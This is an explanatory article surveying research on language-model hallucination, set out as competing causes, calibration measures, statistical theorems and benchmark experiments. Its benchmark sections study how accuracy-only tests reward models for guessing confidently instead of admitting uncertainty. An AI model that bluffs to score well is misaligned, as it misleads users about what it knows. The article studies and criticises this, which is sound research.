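# Whether Language Model Hallucination Reflects Missing Self-Knowledge or Incentives to Guess

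## What are the competing explanations of hallucination, and how could they be told apart?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. They answer many factual questions correctly, but their wrong answers often sound just as fluent and confident. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. Researchers disagree about the cause. Models may be unable to tell what they know from what they don't. They may be able to tell, but have learned in training to answer anyway. Or the network may contain information about what the model knows that never affects its reply.

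In May 2025, for *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author and a researcher at OpenAI. They told the model to give a day and month "if you know". On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn. Later models fail in the same way. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the same team asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. The models' answers were a statistical bandwidth, an investment fund and a group-buying scheme, all of them wrong.

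DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, whereas a model with one firm false belief would have repeated the same one. This suggests that DeepSeek-V3 spread its probability over many dates, so anyone who asks several times can see that it is guessing. It is much less clear whether anything inside the model represents that it is guessing during a single reply and, if something does, why the model didn't answer "I don't know".

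Developers make a model in stages, and each stage could contribute to hallucination. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, in which nobody has marked the sentences true or false. In post-training, which covers all later training, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good replies and apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Developers also evaluate the model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Benchmarks affect models indirectly, because developers choose data, architectures and training methods partly by the scores, so behaviour that scores well tends to persist.

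OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the first paper, sorts responses to questions with a single right answer into right answers, errors and abstentions (declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know"). Hedged replies ("possibly June, but I'm not sure") fit this scheme badly, and researchers treat them inconsistently. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but 4 said their own work had done so. Automatic grading can also mark a correct answer as an error because the reference list omits it, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out. Published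 "hallucination rates" therefore often combine several kinds of error.

### Four places where an honest answer can fail

A model may hallucinate because it does not hold the fact or cannot retrieve it, as presumably happened with DeepSeek-V3 and Kalai's birthday. These two cases are hard to tell apart from outside, so Kim and colleagues reword the question without adding information and see whether any version brings out the right answer. Rewording eliminates some errors but not others. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) checked a similar division by intervening on the models' internal activity. The intervention removed up to 22% of errors where the model had shown elsewhere that it held the fact, but less than 8% where it had not.

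All sides accept that models lack some facts. That explains why an answer is wrong, but not why the model answers instead of saying it doesn't know, as a person normally would if asked for a stranger's birthday.

To distinguish the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong, a model needs an internal signal that predicts whether its answer is right. This signal could be in its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to a reply) or in its output probabilities. Here, self-knowledge means only the ability to make this distinction and implies nothing about consciousness. Holding a fact does not guarantee a good signal. Simhi and colleagues document cases in which a model can produce the right answer to a question but gives a wrong one with high certainty.

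A signal is useful only if it reaches the decision to answer, hedge or abstain, a step called the readout. The policy then sets how likely an answer must be to be correct before the model gives it. A student taking an exam without negative marking may know that she is guessing, and guess anyway because a blank earns nothing.

Psychologists drew a similar line long before language models existed. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) traces the distinction between monitoring one's own knowledge and controlling what one does about it to work by Flavell in 1979 and by Nelson and Narens in 1990. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned it into something measurable. They record a model's confidence in its answer when it has no option to abstain, then offer the option and fit a curve:

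probability of abstaining = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The full version also includes the difficulty of the question. The model's implicit threshold, −β₀/β₁, is the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain, and the size of β₁ determines how steep the curve is. Kumaran and colleagues count both as features of the policy, but it helps to distinguish them. A model with a steep curve and a threshold of 5% confidence uses its confidence signal but still guesses recklessly. If the curve is nearly flat, the signal barely affects the decision, and moving the threshold would not help much.

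The rival explanations put the fault in different places:

- **Missing self-knowledge** locates it in the signal. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, conjecture that models may lack the power to separate their true answers from their errors. *Incentives or Ontology?* takes the position to its limit, as discussed below.
- **Incentives** locates it in the policy. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests give an abstention no more credit than an error, so development favours models that guess.
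- **Readout** locates it in between. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, describe hallucination as "a control failure rather than a knowledge failure": the warning is present and the model answers regardless.

### Measuring confidence and choice

Calibration is agreement between confidence and results. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. People often confuse the two. In an example from Yona and colleagues, a model gets 60% of questions right and reports 60% confidence every time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold because it is the same for every answer.

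The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect score is 1 and chance is 0.5, which is what the constant forecaster scores because it gives every answer the same confidence. A model that gives 99% confidence to all its right answers and 98% to all its wrong ones has an AUROC of 1 but is badly calibrated. Its calibration can easily be fixed by rescaling the confidence numbers afterwards. Common rescaling methods don't change AUROC, though, because they preserve the order of the answers. A paper that reports a model is "well calibrated" therefore hasn't shown that the model can pick out its own errors.

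Three further measures describe what a model does with its confidence. Coverage is the share of questions it answers. Attempted accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. Forced-answer accuracy is the share of all questions it gets right when it must answer every one, so it comes closest of the three to measuring knowledge alone. Kumaran and colleagues report these values for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 1,000 hard four-option questions. Its forced-answer accuracy was 63.7%. When allowed to abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions, so coverage fell to 43.4%, and attempted accuracy rose to 69.1%.

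That is a small gain for skipping more than half the questions. On a separate sample from the same benchmark, the model's output probabilities predicted whether its answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.90. If GPT-4o had withheld its least probable answers, its accuracy on the questions it attempted should have risen far above 69%. The prompt may explain some of the shortfall, because it falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option. Still, the result is roughly what a weak readout would produce.

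What a model should do depends on the price of an error. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and an error costs L points. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average. That is better than nothing exactly when

p > t = L / (1 + L)

The value t is the correctness threshold. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. The 2025 preprint mistakenly prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so even a guess at a birthday with a 1-in-365 chance of being right is worth making. With a penalty of just over 1/364 of a point, the same guess would lose points on average. Kalai and colleagues call a question that states its scoring rule an open rubric. They usually state the rule as t points for abstaining and none for an error, which makes the same decisions optimal.

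An invented example shows how much the choice of score matters. Three models take a test of 100 questions, and each would get 40 right if it had to answer them all. Model A answers every question. Model B declines 50 at random. Model C also declines 50, but uses a good internal signal to choose them.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / declined | 40 / 60 / 0 | 20 / 30 / 50 | 35 / 15 / 50 |
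| Forced-answer accuracy | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Coverage | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy over all questions | 40% | 20% | 35% |
| Attempted accuracy | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −20 | −10 | +20 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −140 | −70 | −10 |

A ranks first on accuracy but last when each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. B has no self-knowledge, even though it makes half as many errors as A and one could fairly report a 50% drop in hallucinations. It withheld right answers at the same rate as wrong ones, so its accuracy on the questions it attempted is the same as A's. If we treat the choice to answer or decline as a crude two-level confidence score, with ties counting half, B's AUROC is 0.5 and C's is about 0.81.

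The last row separates the effect of signal from the effect of policy. With a penalty of 3, C scores below a model that never answers, because its 70% accuracy on attempted questions falls short of the 75% threshold. C's signal is as good as before, but C still applies a cutoff that suited a smaller penalty. A model that followed the stated rule would decline more questions.

### What each explanation predicts

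These measures allow three kinds of test. Researchers can look for a signal inside the model, often with a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a property such as correctness from the activations. They can state a penalty in the prompt and see what changes. They can also reward abstention in training and check which answers the model stops giving.

| | Signal inside the model | Effect of a stated penalty | Effect of rewarding abstention |
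|---|---|---|---|
| Missing self-knowledge | Weak | Fewer answers at most, with right and wrong ones lost alike | Coverage falls and attempted accuracy barely moves, as with Model B |
| Incentives | Strong | More abstention as the penalty rises, with the likeliest errors going first | Errors fall much faster than right answers, as with Model C |
| Readout | Strong | Little change, or change unrelated to the signal | Errors fall selectively if training builds the missing link |

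None of these tests is decisive alone. The incentives and readout explanations both predict a strong signal, so finding one counts only against missing self-knowledge. It counts heavily against the extreme version in *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), which holds that "I do not know" has "no internal correlate" in a transformer, the architecture behind current models, and that no incentive to abstain can therefore cure hallucination. An AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's output probabilities is hard to reconcile with that claim. Yona and colleagues argue more defensibly that signals exist but may be too weak to remove most errors without also removing a great many right answers. A weak probe result does not settle that either, because the probe may be poor. Yona and colleagues discuss this objection but still doubt that a better probe would find a general marker of truth for rare facts.

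The evidence for a readout failure also needs careful interpretation. Nguyen and colleagues compare a model's strongest tendency to answer with its strongest tendency to decline, before it writes its first word. Across ten models and three benchmarks, this margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, yet the models still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. The 27% figure does not by itself establish a readout failure, because a signal with an AUROC of 0.81 will produce some errors at any cutoff, and more at a badly chosen one. The unanswerable questions also differ from the birthday case. They either had no definite answer or came with passages that lacked the needed information, which may be easier for a model to recognise than a gap in its own memory.

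Poor scores under a stated penalty can have several causes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, notes that to benefit from such a penalty, a model must be allowed to abstain, apply the threshold to a probability of being correct, and have a usable estimate of that probability and use it. All 12 versions of small open models that Moon tested at a 75% threshold scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. But when forced to answer, they were right on only 35–61% of the questions, so the low scores could reflect ignorance, bad decisions about when to answer, or both. Moon therefore also checks whether each model is consistent. If a model's beliefs stay fixed, raising the threshold should never increase the share of questions it answers or lead it to answer a question it declined at a lower threshold.

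The incentives explanation also covers two different claims. The first is that the model adjusts its guessing to the scoring it predicts, so stating a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt should change its behaviour immediately. The second is that training has made guessing a fixed habit, so stating a penalty may do very little until the training changes. If a model guesses just as often when the prompt states a penalty, that is evidence against the first claim only.

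Abstention training can distinguish a habit of guessing from a missing uncertainty signal, provided researchers compare models at equal coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered. Otherwise, a model that makes 30 errors can look better than one that makes 60 only because it answers fewer questions. It also helps to measure, before training, how well the model's internal signal separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If the trained model declines about as selectively as that signal would have allowed, training has repaired either how the model reads the signal or its policy for when to answer. If it declines more selectively, it has probably acquired some self-knowledge.

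More than one explanation can also apply to the same model. Suppose Model A has the same signal as C but doesn't use it. Using the signal as C does would remove 45 of A's 60 errors, along with 5 of its right answers, so those 45 errors are due to policy or readout. The signal doesn't catch the other 15, and removing them by abstention would require a better signal or losing more right answers.

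## Why does next-word training produce confident errors in the first place?

Falsehoods in the training text are one source of error, since a model trained on conspiracy theories will repeat some of them. But if every sentence in the text were true, a model that matched the text's frequencies perfectly would never generate a falsehood. Neither would a model that recited training documents at random or answered "I don't know" to everything. So we need an argument to show that a base model, one that has had only pretraining, should still make things up.

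Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to whatever word comes next. If the text so far is "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" and the training data didn't include the date, the best prediction spreads the probability over all the dates in the year. When the model generates text, it picks one of those dates, which is almost certainly wrong.

The confident tone has a separate cause. People who write down a birthday usually state it flatly, and the model reproduces that tone. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that a model is unlikely to break off with "actually never mind, I have no idea", because writers rarely retract a sentence halfway through. A flat statement from a base model therefore does not imply that the model gave it a high probability.

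### Generating text is harder than judging it

Kalai and colleagues turn this intuition into a theorem by comparing two tasks. They divide a large set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, which include "I don't know", and errors, E. The first task is generation, and the model's error rate, err, is the chance that a text it generates falls in E. This rate includes all errors, not just hallucinations.

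The second task is to answer "is this text valid?" Half of the test items come from the training distribution and are valid. The other half are errors picked at random from E. A language model can do this task without further training, because it assigns a probability to every text. Call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and call it an error otherwise. Let err_iiv ("iiv" for "is it valid") be the share of test items that this rule labels wrongly. Theorem 1 then states:

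err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof treats the two kinds of mislabelling separately. The first kind consists of errors that the rule accepts as valid. The model generates each of these with a probability above 1/|E|, but each makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so together they add at least twice as much to the generation error as to the labelling error.

Suppose the valid texts that the rule rejects make up 20% of the training text, and so 10% of the test. A calibrated model also puts 20% of its output below the threshold. Valid texts can take up very little of that 20%, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of it must be errors.

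This argument needs two correction terms. The first, |V|/|E|, is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays, where one date is right and 364 are wrong. The second, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the training text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. Suppose 75% of the training text lies above the threshold but only 70% of the model's output does. Raising all the above-threshold probabilities slightly, and lowering the rest to compensate, would make the model a better predictor, and training optimizes for such improvements. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the rate at which this adjustment would reduce the training loss. For any model flexible enough to make the adjustment, δ is therefore zero once no such gain remains. A δ of zero is a weak kind of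 calibration, since a model that gave every text the same probability would also achieve it.

Suppose one person's birthday never appears in the training data, and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The rule then rejects every date, including the true one, and mislabels half the test. With δ at zero, the theorem requires an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

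A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem because such a model has a large δ. If the training text answers a question with the date 90% of the time and an abstention the other 10%, this model always gives a reply that the text gives only 10% of the time, so δ is 0.9. Next-word training would push the model away from that behaviour. Adding abstentions to the training text does not solve the problem. A calibrated model would learn to write "I don't know" about as often as the writers of that text did, but they wrote it when they didn't know the fact, which may not be when the model doesn't know it.

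### What facts that appear once reveal

For birthdays and similar facts, something countable in the training data predicts the error rate. Kalai and colleagues call these facts arbitrary, because no pattern would let anyone work them out from other facts. They call a question a singleton if the training data answers it exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. With at least 99% probability,

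err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should err on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The "about" matters for smaller datasets. With a million examples the third term is nearly 12 percentage points, which leaves a guaranteed error rate of only about 8%. With a hundred million it is about 1.5 points.

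The 20% is also a share of mentions, not people. The theorem assumes that questions about each person come up as often as they do in the training data, so a test mostly about obscure people would produce more errors.

The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing and to I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. If a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 sightings, 200 of them of species she saw only once, the chance that her next bird is a species new to her list is about 20%. This is because a sighting's species is missing from the other 999 only if she saw it once, which is true of 200 of the 1,000 sightings. In the same way, the share of facts that appear once in the training data estimates how much the data leaves out.

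In Kalai and colleagues' proof, the ideal learner remembers every fact it has seen, even once, so it gets the singletons right and errs only on facts it has never seen. Nothing it does can depend on an unseen birthday, so the proof can treat that birthday as if it were drawn at random after training. This learner's error rate is close to the singleton rate, so no general lower bound on errors could be much higher. Real models may also forget facts they saw once, which would add errors.

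Nearly all country capitals, by contrast, appear many times in the training data, so their singleton rate is close to zero. The theorem therefore does not imply that models must make errors on capitals, and models do rarely get them wrong.

### Testing the prediction

Nobody can easily count how often each fact appears in a commercial model's training data, so Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, built small datasets where they controlled the count. ("Monofact" is an older name for a singleton.) They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. The slope of one half is compatible with the theory, because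 the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

The bigram result is weaker support than it appears, because a bigram model sees only the previous item. It can attach one film's director to another film's genre even if it has seen both records many times, so some of the false records come from the model's short memory and not from missing facts. Miao and Kearns found that models with a longer memory hallucinated less, though the overall pattern stayed the same.

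They then fine-tuned four small transformers, two from the T5 family and two from GPT-2, on invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with lower singleton rates again hallucinated less. To test the calibration term, they deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times each near the end of training. The smaller T5 model's hallucination rate fell by about 40%, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. The repetition made the model return more often to facts it had learned well.

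In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots, early repetition reduced hallucination by only 8–10%, and late repetition increased it. The experiments therefore support the direction of the theory, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Miao and Kearns also measured hallucination in text that the models generated freely, with no option to abstain. Their paper, published in *PNAS* in February 2026, lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology". These initials and affiliations match Kalai and Vempala, so the paper is not fully independent confirmation.

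The theory also assumes that the training data gives no clues about unseen facts. That is reasonable for a stranger's birthday but not for much of science. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, instead assume that some unseen statements are more plausible than others. They then trained models to propose chemical formulas and DNA changes that the models could not have seen. More singletons in the training data led to more correct proposals. The same tendency to go beyond the training data produces both hallucinations and discoveries, so removing rare facts to reduce hallucinations may also reduce discoveries.

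### Errors that come from a poor model

Some errors occur even when no fact is missing. In Kalai and colleagues' preprint, DeepSeek-V3 was asked to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although there is only one. Other models gave answers as high as 7. The question contains the spelling, but language models read text in chunks called tokens, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons in writing before it answers, spells the word out letter by letter and counts correctly.

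Trigram models, the standard language models of the 1980s and 1990s, have the same problem. They predict each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of" in both cases, so it cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the two sentences are equally common and these are the only two endings, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much training text it is given.

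The validity theorem covers both kinds of error, because anything that makes valid and invalid texts hard to tell apart raises err_iiv. A better model can fix letter-counting errors, but no model can work out a birthday that is missing from its training data.

Invented book and article references seem to be poor-model errors. Authors advertise their work, so most titles appear many times in the training data and the singleton rate should be low. Yet models have been notorious for making up references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, since a network has to store titles alongside everything else it learns. If so, these errors should become rarer as models improve.

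### Is hallucination inevitable?

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the singleton result, without questions or abstentions. Their theorem applies to models that are still calibrated in the way pretraining makes them. They expected post-training to reduce hallucination while making models somewhat less calibrated, and they explicitly reject the view, encouraged by the paper's title, that hallucination can never be eliminated.

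Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They show that any model that puts probability on statements outside its training data will, with high probability, hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data doesn't remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements. To avoid hallucinating in this setting, a model has to keep to statements it has seen or decline to answer, which fits Miao and Kearns's finding that repeating some facts can help.

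A stronger claim of inevitability comes from computability theory, the study of what computer programs can and cannot do. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and the single correct output. They number all possible questions and all models of the kind now in use, counting each stage of a model's training separately. They then define a "truth" in which the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question, and a variant of the construction makes every model wrong about infinitely many.

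The proof is valid, but it explains little about why models get facts such as birthdays wrong. It constructs a ground truth that contradicts the models, and it doesn't measure how often they err on questions that people ask. Infinitely many errors can still be a tiny share of all questions, as *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues. Xu and colleagues also accept that their theorem does not apply to a model that can consult an outside source, and that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

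This last concession is the core of the reply from Kalai and colleagues. They describe a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers what these cover and says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. It would predict ordinary text poorly, with a large δ, but a chatbot doesn't need to do that well. A model that lacks an arbitrary fact must still either abstain or guess.

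### Does a base model's ignorance show?

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some sign of which facts it lacks. The theorem doesn't show whether it has one. For example, two hypothetical models are asked for birthdays, and each has training data that covers 80% of the questions.

The first, the memoriser, is the ideal learner from the singleton proof. For the 80% of birthdays it has seen, it gives the right date a probability of 1. For the other 20%, it gives each date a probability of 1/365. The second, the flat model, has imperfect recall. For every person, it gives one date a probability of 80% and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the other dates. The date it favours is right for 80% of people.

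Both models have a δ of zero, and the theorem gives both nearly the same minimum error rate, about 20%. Each is wrong about that often if it always gives its most likely date. But the memoriser could avoid all of its errors, and lose almost none of its right answers, by declining whenever its best date had a probability below 50%. No cutoff could separate the flat model's errors from its right answers, as with the model that always reported 60% confidence. In the terms used earlier, the memoriser has nearly perfect self-knowledge and the flat model has none.

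The theorem therefore explains why models lack facts, and why next-word training leads them to state something anyway. It does not support the view that models cannot tell which facts they lack. To show that their bound is nearly the best possible, Kalai and colleagues use a learner that could avoid almost every error by checking its own probabilities. Kalai and Vempala similarly noted in 2023 that even an ideal "super-intelligent" model should hallucinate if its goal is to predict text. They regarded evidence that models can detect their own hallucinations as consistent with their theory.

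Real base models seem to carry some of this information. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured confidence by sampling answers repeatedly and grouping those with the same meaning. Base models were well calibrated on four sets of open-ended questions. The flat model would also be well calibrated, so researchers have to measure discrimination separately, including in signals inside the network.

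Errors caused by a poor model may also be harder to detect than errors caused by missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, which showed that it was guessing. But its counts of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" were always 2 or 3, so someone who took agreement between answers as a sign of knowledge would have been fairly confident in a wrong number.

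## Do accuracy-only tests reward guessing?

Next-word training gives a base model no incentive to hold back a guess. Developers train chatbots further, partly to stop them from making things up, but chatbots still do it. Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests report accuracy, the share of all questions a model gets right, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer.

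### Why leaving a blank never pays

Kalai and colleagues state the point formally as Observation 1. It covers a single question and a grader that gives every possible response either 1 or 0, with 0 for every abstention. The test-taker knows these rules but not which response earns the 1. The observation is that, whatever the test-taker believes about which response that is, abstaining is never the best choice, or even tied for best.

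Whatever the right answer is, some response other than an abstention earns the point. The number of such responses is finite, so the test-taker's probabilities of scoring with each of them add up to at least 1. At least one response must therefore have some chance of earning the point, whereas an abstention has none.

The proof shows that accuracy-only tests favour guessing, but not by how much. Ravikumar compares several well-known tests in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026). On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that picks at random can expect 25% of the points on questions it knows nothing about. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, the model has to write the number itself, so a blind guess earns almost nothing. A cautious model that declines to answer therefore gives up many more points on MMLU than on GSM8K.

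Observation 1 holds however good the model's self-knowledge is. On an accuracy-only test, a model that could identify all its wrong answers should still give them, and it would score no higher than a model that gave the same answers without knowing which were wrong. Such tests therefore give developers no reason to improve a model's internal signal of which questions it can answer, or to make the model use that signal when deciding whether to answer. If models have poor self-knowledge, accuracy-only tests may be one of the causes, in which case both explanations would be partly right.

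### What ten influential benchmarks reward

To find out how common this kind of grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined four influential leaderboards in June 2025. Two of them combine several tests:

- **HELM Capabilities** uses MMLU-Pro and GPQA (difficult multiple-choice questions), IFEval (following instructions such as "do not use any commas"), Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and WildBench (real conversations with users).
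- **The Open LLM Leaderboard** shares MMLU-Pro, GPQA and IFEval, and adds BBH (a set of 23 hard tasks), the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, and MuSR (multi-step reasoning).

The other two leaderboards each rank models on a single test. SWE-bench has 2,294 software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub, and Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions. Nine of the ten tests across all the leaderboards give no credit for abstaining.

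The exception is WildBench, where another language model grades each response from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets a 3 or 4, and a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets a 5 or 6. "I don't know" would probably get some credit, a 3 or 4, but less than a helpful-looking answer with an invented fact could get. Kalai and colleagues inferred this from the instructions and did not measure how the grader treats abstentions.

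Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but this doesn't measure hallucination. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that got every question wrong and reported 0% confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero. Some tests outside the main rankings do credit "I don't know". For example, it is often the right answer on BBQ, a test of social bias on HELM's separate safety leaderboard.

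Some of the ten tests are more relevant to factual hallucination than others. A failed attempt at a SWE-bench problem produces bad code, which the test suite catches, whereas a reader may believe an invented birthday. Kalai and colleagues want to add penalties to SWE-bench too. But Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, argued when announcing its own factual test, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), that models should never make up facts, while attempts that might fail can be useful in coding.

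AA-Omniscience subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer. Artificial Analysis gave much the same reason as Kalai and colleagues, that without penalties, models "and the labs training them" have an incentive to attempt every question. The company has since added the test to its headline ranking, the Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination. The *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right.

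Applied to the three invented models from earlier, this formula gives Model A (the guesser) 4.0 of the 15 available points, Model B (which declines at random) 5.1 and Model C (which declines selectively) 7.3. However, a model that declined every question would earn 5.0 and also beat A, so this part of the index can reward a model that tells its users nothing. Another part of the index, a version of Humanity's Last Exam with a 10% weight, still rewards guessing because it counts only right answers.

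### A check that cuts errors and lowers accuracy

Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, to test whether a method that reduces hallucination also improves the scores people look at. Developers often report accuracy as the main score on SimpleQA, though its creators did not intend this.

In February 2026 the team ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, first unmodified and then with a simple consistency check. In the check, the model answers the question twice, independently, and is then shown both answers and judges whether they are consistent. The system returns the first answer if they are and abstains if they conflict.

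The initial prompts included no information about scoring. The check lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 but raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each error carried a penalty of 1. All four models showed the same pattern. The share of errors is the accuracy minus the penalised score. The table shows approximate results per 100 questions, without and with the check.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Attempted accuracy |
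|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 | 72% → 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 | 53% → 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 | 51% → 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 | 55% → 63% |

The check removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's errors and only a seventh of its right answers, but a developer who looked only at the first column would reject the check for every model. As a two-level confidence score, it has an AUROC of about 0.77 for GPT-5 but only about 0.63 for Claude Opus 4.5, perhaps because Claude had already declined a third of the questions, including many that the check might have caught.

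The check uses only the model's own answers, with no search engine, answer key or second model, so those answers contained a usable sign of error that the default reply did not reflect. This is strong evidence against the view that models have no self-knowledge. As with DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays, though, the sign appears only when someone compares replies, and a model that answers once may not have access to it. About 14 of GPT-5's 44 wrong answers also passed the check, because the model judged its two attempts consistent.

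Kalai and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the scoring rule in the prompt, using penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. This time the check improved every model's score at every penalty. With a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. Even the 0.18 was well above the 0.05 that GPT-5 scored when the prompt did not mention a penalty, so GPT-5 was able to hold back at least some of its guesses when told about the penalty.

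With no penalty, GPT-5's score rose only from 0.50 to 0.51, and the other models gained 1 or 2 points out of 100. Declining can't raise the score when errors aren't penalized, so in this condition the check had the model pick the better of its two answers and never abstain. This change of method, rather than the stated rule, might explain the gain, since a developer who knows that a benchmark counts only accuracy could have the model pick the better answer without stating the rule. But such a system would also guess when users ask it questions. If the prompt states the rule, the same system can guess on a test where errors aren't penalized and decline where they are, so a developer doesn't have to choose between a good score and a careful model.

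### Would different tests produce different models?

Observation 1 concerns what a test-taker should do, and the SimpleQA experiment concerns how scores change. Kalai and colleagues link these to the behaviour of actual models with an argument about selection. Suppose two versions of a model have the same knowledge, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses. The version that guesses will score higher on nearly all of the ten benchmarks. A developer who keeps whichever version scores higher will therefore keep that one, even if nobody wanted a model that guesses. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini, but its accuracy is slightly lower.

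Penalties for wrong answers can reverse much larger gaps in accuracy. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) rescored published results from four groups of models. Eight pairs of models switched order at penalties below 2.3 points. In one pair, a model with 16% accuracy overtook one with 39% once the penalty reached about 0.83 points.

The argument still lacks evidence that developers do choose in this way, and that their choices make models guess more. Kalai and colleagues reply that scores "are effectively optimized throughout LLM development". Three of the four work or have worked at OpenAI, so they are well placed to know, but this is testimony about common practice. They do not document a case in which a developer dropped a method for reducing hallucination because it lowered accuracy. In their plain-language companion article, they make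 the more careful claim that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but motivate developers to build models that guess.

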